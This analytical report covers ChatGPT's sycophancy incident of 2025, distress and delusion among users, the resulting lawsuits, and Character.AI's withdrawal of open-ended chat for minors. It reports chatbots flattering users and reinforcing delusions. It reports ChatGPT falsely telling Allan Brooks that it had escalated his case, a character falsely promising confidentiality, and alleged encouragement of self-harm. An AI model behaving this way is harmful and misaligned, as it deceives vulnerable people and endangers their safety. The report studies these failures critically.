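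OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week or two to write a rough sycophancy test. The delay would have done little harm because ChatGPT already had a working model. OpenAI did have reasonable grounds to launch, since a few testers' impressions are subjective and a company that let them veto any update might release very little. But it called the launch "the wrong call", and Willison (2025), who compared its account to a good report on a service outage, judged that its biggest mistake was giving the metrics more weight than the testers' impressions.

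The measured response time also depends on whether the testers' objection counts as the first warning. If it does, OpenAI detected the fault before the general release began, and all of the three to four days before Sunday's patch were response time. Counting only from Altman's admission makes the response look like two days. Either way, better monitoring after launch could have saved a day or two at most, while acting on the testers' doubts would have spared most users the update.

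### The choice of GG as the version to restore

OpenAI replaced HH with the version it had released in late March, which staff called GG. It told users that they now had an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. That was a fair description compared with HH, but people had complained about GG too. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* quotes a user who called ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met" on 18 April, six days before HH began rolling out. eWeek traced the problem to the update of 27 March. In a post on 27 April, quoted in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, which would include GG, the update before HH.

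OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors. The same training shapes a model's abilities and personality, so the company could not combine an older personality with the newer abilities and had to choose among complete versions. In addition to the rollback, it patched the system prompt of the version that stayed in service, but this patch had the same limits as Sunday night's.

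OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report that accompanied the next default model in August, provides the clearest evidence of how much sycophancy remained after the rollback. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy on a fixed set of conversations, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the new model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than those from the GPT-4o still in service.

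OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the new model may have learned to get good scores as well as to flatter people less, much as HH had learned to please raters. OpenAI did not publish scores for HH or for the versions before GG, so nobody can calculate how much of the problem the rollback removed. GPT-4o may also have changed between April and August. But the direction of these figures is hard to doubt, and it agrees with To Vima's reporting that the restored model was still sycophantic.

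GPT-4o remained the default for about 100 days after the rollback, and some users had mental health crises during that time. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT only in February 2026. The rollback reversed the sudden change that had caused the outcry, but it also made the incident look finished while a milder form of the same fault was still reaching hundreds of millions of people. Running the same test conversations on HH, GG and one or two older versions would have shown OpenAI what it was restoring, but it had no such test ready in April.

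### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and false statements as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other evaluations and its A/B tests, and give hands-on testing more weight. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a new model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

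OpenAI's promise of announcements is the easiest to check. Its *Model Release Notes* now cover even small changes, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teasing phrases like "You'll never believe". Most entries do not mention limitations, and the record has gaps. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time one model spent reasoning before it answered, and accidentally did the same to a setting meant for longer reasoning. Both changes appear in an entry dated 4 February, 25 days later, the day OpenAI corrected the mistake.

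The same notes also record that on 6 June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Unlike the April rollback, this one did not follow a public outcry. The same monitoring would probably not have caught HH, since flattery does not normally break a content rule.

OpenAI built a sycophancy test, as the GPT-5 scores show, and used one for at least one minor update. After complaints that GPT-5 was too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier". In an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum, the company said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The update was the sort of small personality change that had escaped testing in April.

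OpenAI then stopped publishing the scores, at least for its default models. The safety reports for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 contain no sycophancy score. OpenAI may still run the test privately. It now publishes tests of emotional reliance and of conversations in which a user shows signs of delusion or mania instead. These overlap with the sycophancy test but do not replace it, because a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

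The newer tests found problems that the sycophancy score had missed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, reports how the August version of GPT-5, which had scored so well on sycophancy, did on these tests. Only 51% of its answers were acceptable on emotional reliance and 27% on mental health. After an update on 3 October, the figures were 98% and 93%. OpenAI had deliberately built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores exaggerate how often the August model failed in ordinary use. Even so, a model can flatter much less than its predecessor and still respond badly to someone who is losing touch with reality.

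A/B tests have changed more than any other part of the process. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes trials that measured how often the model gave harmful answers in sensitive conversations, as well as whether people liked the model. Such answers are rare and the trials were small, so the estimates had wide margins of error. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that automated monitors checked large samples of trial conversations and found deception in 1.6% of the reasoning model's answers in real traffic.

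By April 2026 OpenAI could also estimate some of these rates before releasing a new model. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI removed names and other identifying details from recent conversations, had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates can be significantly biased. The method would have suited the problem of April 2025 well, because HH and GG could have answered the same few thousand real questions and a grader could have counted how often each flattered the user. Nearly 200 partners also tried GPT-5.5 early. This is the closest published match to the promised trial phase, although the testers were selected partners rather than ordinary volunteers.

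It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would now stop a launch because of behaviour problems. The clearest example is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes alignment tests that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it widely. But those tests followed a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and they concern a model that can act on its own and attack computer systems. The commercial pressure that favoured HH has also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says people return because ChatGPT is useful to them.

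OpenAI released several later models that did worse than their predecessors on some safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports worse results on self-harm, and the company launched the model after its online trials showed no increase in bad answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the same kind of check after results on emotional reliance worsened by an amount that was not statistically significant.

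The August 2026 update is the hardest to reconcile with the promise. *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules in simulated long conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI again relied on its online trials, which had shown no increase, and launched the model. It said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. Its reasoning was better than in April 2025, because the trials now looked for harmful answers instead of approval, the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, and the new model still did better than the May version. But OpenAI had warned in its report on GPT-5.1 that small trials measure rare harms imprecisely, so a trial that finds no increase may have been too small to detect one.

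## Distress and delusion among ChatGPT users, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to ChatGPT within days because the flattery was so obvious. By then a slower incident had also begun. Some people were talking to ChatGPT for hours a day about imaginary discoveries, or confiding suicidal thoughts to it, and its answers sometimes made things worse. These conversations were a tiny share of the total, and OpenAI was not monitoring for them. It published its first estimate of their number in October 2025. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model involved in most of the known cases, from ChatGPT.

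### Emails that did not look like complaints

In March 2025 Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was how the new behaviour got "on our radar".

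These emails are the first known warning about this incident. They were easy to underrate because the writers were delighted with the product. OpenAI also could not quickly find out how many other users were having similar conversations. Its investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child sexual abuse material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

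OpenAI had some reason to expect trouble. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, asked an earlier model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told The New York Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This suggested that OpenAI should look at its heaviest users first, though it does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since people who are lonely or unwell may turn to a chatbot more often.

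### Allan Brooks and the report that went nowhere

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent three weeks in a conversation with ChatGPT that convinced him he had discovered a new kind of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day. Brooks escaped the delusion with the help of Google's Gemini chatbot. He had been using GPT-4o after the April rollback, so restoring the earlier version had not removed the danger.

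Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript and published an analysis in October 2025. He labeled messages by type using classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed and released in March, the same month as the emails. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

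Adler's test shows that existing tools could recognise the problem in this conversation, but not that they could have picked Brooks out from hundreds of millions of users, because Adler already knew the conversation had gone badly. A model that flatters everyone would set off the same classifiers in many harmless chats. OpenAI had called the classifiers a first step without committing to use them, and it is not known whether the company was running them on live conversations in May. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

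When Brooks realised he had been misled, he told ChatGPT that he needed to report what had happened. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was marked for human review. These claims were false because ChatGPT had no way to file a report. They were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added the feature. A false confirmation like this can do further harm, because a user who believes the company already knows may not contact anyone else.

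After recognising the fault in ChatGPT, Brooks reported it to OpenAI's support team. He described the psychological harm in detail and included excerpts from the chat. He got several automated messages before he reached a person, and according to Adler the replies were largely generic or beside the point. They included advice on personalisation settings, and support staff did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team.

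OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. The statement does not address the failure of its human support. Adler recommended staffing support teams properly, prompting users to start new chats, and searching by concept instead of keyword. A keyword search would probably have missed Brooks, whose messages were mostly about mathematics.

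### A lawsuit, a new model and a failed withdrawal

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT occasionally suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Testing a chatbot's answer to a single alarming question would not reveal this weakness.

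OpenAI had started work on the problem before the lawsuit. In June, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5's replies were less validating and challenged delusional thinking.

OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o completely at the same time. According to To Vima, users protested so strongly that the company soon restored the model for paying subscribers. This left most people with the safer model, but those who paid to keep GPT-4o probably included many of the users most attached to it.

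OpenAI then tried to protect people without taking their preferred model away. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, whichever model the user had chosen. By late September it was testing this system, and GPT-4o users had noticed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system chose a model for each message, switched only temporarily, and told users which model was active if they asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some people who thought they were still talking to GPT-4o were therefore getting answers from another model.

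Routing of this kind is a patch that can help only if the software detects distress. Over the autumn OpenAI also began searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and parental controls that can alert parents if a child indicates plans for self-harm. On 3 October it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress.

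Outside experts agreed that GPT-5 was safer but still found gaps. In October psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many messages. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in a set of difficult long conversations. Both findings can be true, because a model can keep refusing dangerous requests and still fail to detect that someone is gradually getting worse.

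### How OpenAI estimated the number of people affected

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. Its staff had written detailed descriptions of warning signs and of good and bad responses, had outside clinicians review them, and then analysed a sample of real conversations from after the release of GPT-5. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), with numbers of people based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

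| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Reduction in bad answers, GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which clinicians judged answers to difficult conversations. The groups overlap, so adding up their sizes would count some people twice.

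The harm was hard to see from inside the company because these percentages are so small. In a given week, a random sample of 1,000 users would include, on average, fewer than one person whose conversations showed signs of psychosis or mania. Tessa's researchers could read every transcript, but OpenAI needed software to search for these cases.

Detection software makes many mistakes when the condition it is meant to detect is rare. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, which raises its estimates. The estimates are also lowered by people who hide their distress or whose delusions sound like ordinary enthusiasm. OpenAI published no margins of error and warned that the figures could change materially as its methods improved.

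The estimates also do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Mental illness is common, and many of these users would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. The sample was taken after spring 2025, when GPT-4o was the default, so it does not show how common such conversations were then. The estimates cover a single week, and more people would show these signs over a year.

Mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. This is compatible with the 0.07%, since far more people are vulnerable than are in crisis in any given week. Counts of documented cases are much lower. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims,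 had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o. The number of people ChatGPT seriously harmed probably lies between these counts and OpenAI's estimates, which is a very wide range.

OpenAI also estimated that its latest model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in these conversations. The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o found smaller improvements, as the table shows, although it used harder conversations and a different baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the result of any such test depends partly on who judges the answers. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's general warning that AI companies tend to publish material that makes them look good. That is a reason to treat the reported improvements with some caution,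 although OpenAI also published an unflattering estimate that over a million people a week might be considering suicide.

### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT

In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said publicly that few people still used the model. Only 0.1% of users chatted with it each day, though that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. To Vima, citing people briefed on the decision, reported that officials gave another reason in internal meetings, which was that the company found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

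OpenAI retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT, where business customers could still use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available to outside developers. Other operators could therefore still offer chatbots based on GPT-4o after OpenAI had stopped.

The decision to retire GPT-4o distressed many users. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, said that the model talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. He called retiring it "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said the model had made her more confident and feared that its removal could lead to suicides. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the retirement.

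The families suing OpenAI thought the retirement came far too late. Jay Edelson, a lawyer in some of the cases, alleges that the company "had knowledge that their chatbot was killing people". Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, also called the decision overdue and said many people were still in their delusions.

GPT-4o may well have helped Estrella and harmed others. It affirmed people's feelings and encouraged them, which could comfort a lonely person or strengthen a delusion. Personal accounts cannot show which effect was more common, and nobody appears to have compared GPT-4o's users with similar people who used another model. In October 2025, Altman said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. He promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for the time being.

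The families have a strong argument about timing, because OpenAI had a safer model in August 2025 and the clinicians' results by October. The best defence of the delay is that withdrawing GPT-4o suddenly could hurt people who depended on it, as the reaction in August suggested. That would justify retiring it gradually, with extra protection for people still using it. But OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August and was only beginning to test its routing system in late September, so for several weeks some of the most attached users had the old model without that protection.

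The response time depends on which correction counts as containment. Counting from the March emails, OpenAI took five months to replace GPT-4o as the default, six or seven to release the October update and about eleven to retire the model from ChatGPT. The August change of default is the best one to count because it changed the behaviour for most users, although it did not protect those who went back to GPT-4o. Detection time is harder to measure because nobody has identified the day the fault began. If it began with the updates of early 2025 that made ChatGPT more like a friend, the first warning came within weeks or a few months, and most of the delay came after that warning.

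### The lawsuits by December 2026

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate the California cases so that one court could handle their shared questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, while To Vima counts 13. The counts may differ because the coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), leaves out at least one further case for now. The order includes Brooks's lawsuit.

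By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most accuse OpenAI of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and some also name Microsoft as a defendant. The cases have moved slowly. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

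A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defect even if it took reasonable care. The families argue that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so strict liability does not apply. No ruling on this point was known at the start of December. If OpenAI wins it, the plaintiffs will have to rely more on negligence, and the March 2025 emails and Brooks's messages to support would become important evidence of what the company knew and when.

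The plaintiffs will also have to show that ChatGPT contributed to the harm, which may be harder for people who were already ill. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a case brought by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. OpenAI could argue that his illness explains what happened, while his lawyers could argue that a product with hundreds of millions of users must be safe for people with common illnesses. This is less of a problem for Brooks, who had no such history.

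Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege, among other things, that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, encouraged self-harm and given dangerous medical advice. A case about misleading claims may avoid some of the difficulty of proving why a particular person died. The states are seeking penalties, damages and court orders that would make OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

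OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and models adapted for younger users. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI had also introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards, in August.

### Newer safeguards and a death after GPT-4o's retirement

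In May 2026 OpenAI described another safeguard, called safety summaries, for risks that become clear only over time. The summaries address the weakness that the Stanford psychiatrists had found. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries, so they seem to do little harm to the quality of those answers. But the summaries focus on self-harm and harm to others. They might not cover someone like Brooks, who threatened nobody and was excited about a mathematical discovery.

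One of the newest lawsuits concerns a death that came after many of these changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His family alleges in the lawsuit that the chatbot acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas unprompted. They also allege that he told it about his suicidal thoughts in late March, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. Parental controls can help only if a parent sets them up, and his father, Charbel Habib, said the family had never worried about the technology.

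The court has not tested these allegations, and one case cannot show how often the newer safeguards fail. But if the family's account is accurate, the fault continued after GPT-4o. The worse self-harm results of OpenAI's August 2026 model also came from simulated long conversations, where the company had admitted a year earlier that its safeguards could weaken.

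## Character.AI and the withdrawal of open-ended chat for minors

On 25 November 2025 Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with them. These conversations were the main part of its product, and they remained available to adults. The company had first tried to make them safer, much as OpenAI was doing with ChatGPT. The change came 21 months after the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user from Florida, and 13 months after his mother sued the company.

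### Chatbots written by their users

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Its users give a character a personality and publish it for others to talk to. Some characters imitated celebrities or children's cartoon figures, and others presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). The company said the service was safe for users aged 13 and over (Dupré, 2026, *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*).

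Character.AI was the operator, the vendor and, for most of its life, the model provider, so it controlled almost every layer of the service except the character descriptions. Any user could write one, and it works much like a system prompt. The company could delete a harmful character, but someone else could publish a similar one. A distressed teenager might also take a therapist character for real help, even if its author meant it as role-play.

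Some of these characters also misled people about privacy. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that a therapist character promised testers from two US consumer groups that their words would stay "just between you and me". But the company stored every exchange on its servers (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026) and, according to its own documentation, trained models on users' conversations.

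### The Setzer case and the first patches

Setzer died by suicide in February 2024 after talking to one of the characters for months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She also accused the company and its founders of knowingly marketing a predatory product to children, according to Common Sense Media (2024). The company offered its condolences and confirmed that Setzer had been a user. No court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

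Character.AI announced its first new safeguards along with the condolences, and stronger ones over the following year:

| Announced | Measure | What it changed | How a minor could still be exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Crisis pop-up | Certain words about suicide or self-harm were meant to bring up a hotline | By using other words |
| December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers | Made sensitive or suggestive answers less likely | By giving an adult's birth date |
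| December 2024 | Parental controls | Helped parents manage time on the site | If no parent knew about the account |
| October 2025 | Daily time limit | Two hours at first, then less | By passing as an adult |
| October 2025 | End of open-ended chat | Closed conversations with characters to under-18s | By passing as an adult |

Futurism soon tested suicide-themed characters and found that the pop-up rarely appeared, even after explicit and urgent statements of suicidal intent. Little had changed weeks later. Explicit statements are the easiest to detect, so a few test conversations before launch would probably have exposed the failure.

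The separate model followed a second lawsuit, in which Texas families alleged, among other things, that a chatbot had hinted it was acceptable for a child to kill their parents. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the company developed this model within a month. It was meant to steer conversations away from sensitive content even when a teenager asked for it. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* adds that the company had begun to purge characters, but incompletely.

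Futurism's investigations found characters open to minors that were dedicated to suicide, self-harm and eating disorder coaching. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) notes, in a list of earlier coverage, that Futurism's reporters also found imitations of Setzer. Character.AI was defending a lawsuit over his death and could easily have blocked his name.

### What the company could have seen before the lawsuits

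Garcia alleged that Character.AI knew or should have known that its product would harm minors. Whether it should have known is easier to assess, because the company had the conversations. It could have searched them for statements about suicide before October 2024, since the keyword search it announced that month was an old technique.

OpenAI later reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning. If the same share applied to Character.AI's 20 million users, the search would have had to find about 30,000 people. A few staff could not have reviewed that many cases, but software could have shown each person a hotline and passed the most serious cases to staff. Detection is harder on Character.AI than on ChatGPT because characters in role-play often talk about death, so a keyword search would raise many false alarms.

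The company could have found the worst characters without reading private conversations, because their names and descriptions were on a public site, where reporters found them. Users on Reddit had also complained that characters made sexual advances in unrelated conversations, and Dupré argues that anyone who used the service could see how intimate it had become. This is good evidence that the company could have recognised the general danger.

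It is much weaker evidence that anyone there knew about Setzer. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that by 2026 the company was assigning internal risk scores to users it had flagged. If the scoring already existed in early 2024 and had flagged Setzer, Garcia's claim about what the company knew would be far stronger. The lawsuit ended in a settlement, so no trial tested that question.

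### Why the company removed a group of users

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI told under-18s that their access to open-ended chat would end in 27 days. It limited them to two hours a day at first and planned to reduce this steadily, Fortune (2025) reported. According to a US Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), customers a year later spent an average of two hours a day on the platform. If teenagers in 2025 were similar, the initial limit affected only the heavier users.

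Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company now doubted whether long, intimate conversations were suitable for teenagers at all, so another patch would not have been enough. Rolling back to an earlier version would not have helped either, because every earlier version had offered the same kind of conversation.

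The ban applied only to minors and did not change the characters, so a lonely 19-year-old could still talk to them. In 2026 the company announced further measures, including closer monitoring of conversations and more help for users who mentioned self-harm.

The ban covered about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users. These users could still make videos and stories with the characters and read their old conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

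### How the age checks could fail

The ban depended on finding teenagers who had said they were adults. Character.AI combined its own age-estimation system with tools from Persona, an identity-checking company. According to TechBriefly (2025), the company could ask for a face scan or an identity document if these were not enough.

EMARKETER reported that in the meantime the company estimated age from the type of character a user chose. A teenager who prefers adult romantic characters may be mistaken for an adult, and may also be among those who most need protection. Teenagers could get past the later checks with an older sibling's face or a parent's document, or could borrow an adult's account.

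Detecting minors who say they are adults is difficult, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose 18 million users say they are adults, but one million of them are minors. A system that detects 80% of these minors misses 200,000. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 17 million real adults, it flags 850,000 adults and 800,000 minors, so more than half of those flagged are adults. The company must then ask everyone flagged for a face scan or a document, or accept that more minors will get through. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child safety advocates praised the ban, but that questions remained about how the company would verify ages.

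### Too late for some and too sudden for others

Karandeep Anand, then the company's chief executive, called the ban "a very bold step". Critics thought it was overdue. Futurism pointed out that the announcement mentioned none of the lawsuits and cited no internal safety research. By then several more families had sued Character.AI, and the parents of Adam Raine had sued OpenAI.

If Garcia's lawsuit counts as the first warning, the response time was 13 months. The crisis pop-up came much sooner, but it appeared too rarely to count as containment.

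In December 2024, Character.AI assigned a separate model to the accounts of teenagers who had given their real age. It could have closed open-ended chat to them then, but it took another 11 months. The delay is partly defensible. Evidence about chatbots and teenagers was thin in 2024, and Common Sense Media's risk assessment acknowledged that companions might help with loneliness, although it called the support for this shaky. Age checks also take time to build and require people to hand over sensitive data, but the company needed them only for teenagers who had not given their real age, and it could have added them later.

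The opposite concern is that some teenagers lost a companion they depended on. Common Sense Media had warned that users could form unhealthy attachments to the characters, and the adults who protested against the retirement of GPT-4o show how painful such a loss can be. Reducing hours gradually and keeping old conversations accessible may have softened the change. Still, 27 days is a short time to find a teenager other support, especially if no adult knows about the attachment. A better plan would have stopped new conversations immediately, allowed longer for existing ones to end, and offered the heaviest users contact with a trained person.

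### Settlements, a state lawsuit and bankruptcy

Character.AI settled the families' cases in 2026 for undisclosed sums. News of the Garcia settlement broke in January, and the court dismissed her case in October. On 8 January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue a company over harm by chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state alleged that the platform had no meaningful age verification or effective filters, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary of the complaint. It also alleged that the company had used minors' personal disclosures to improve its model and concealed this. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reports that Kentucky asked for civil penalties and an order to stop the company from deploying the technology the state called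 dangerous.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The ban alone cannot explain the failure, because the service had never made a profit. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to a court declaration by the chief executive that the news site 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny cited in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

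### Who gets the chat records

The company planned to sell its platform together with the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data also included location details and the internal risk scores. In October the company had told users that its privacy policy still protected them. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called that policy "ambiguous" and quoted one of the chatbots, which had told a user that it would share nothing without permission. The chatbot had no power to keep that promise, just as ChatGPT had no power to report Allan Brooks's conversation when it claimed to have done so.

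The first offer for the platform was $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Under pressure from the court, Character.AI revealed that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected that the agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use or resell the data. According to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests. On 18 November a privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, was appointed to review the sale.

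Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai says that adults' accounts and chats will move to the buyer so that the service can continue, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

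That exclusion may not cover every chat written by a minor. Someone who used the service at 16 in 2023 is now an adult, so their teenage conversations could move to the buyer. So could those of a minor who gave a false birth date and passed the age checks. The attorneys general had asked for broader protection, covering any chat written while the user was a minor.

Keeping the minors' records from the buyer protects their privacy, but deleting the records would destroy evidence. The chats and risk scores could show when the company first detected danger, how often the pop-up failed and whether staff acted on warnings. Kentucky's lawyers may need these records, and so may families who have not yet sued. Former users can export their own data, but a bereaved parent may not be able to get into a child's account.

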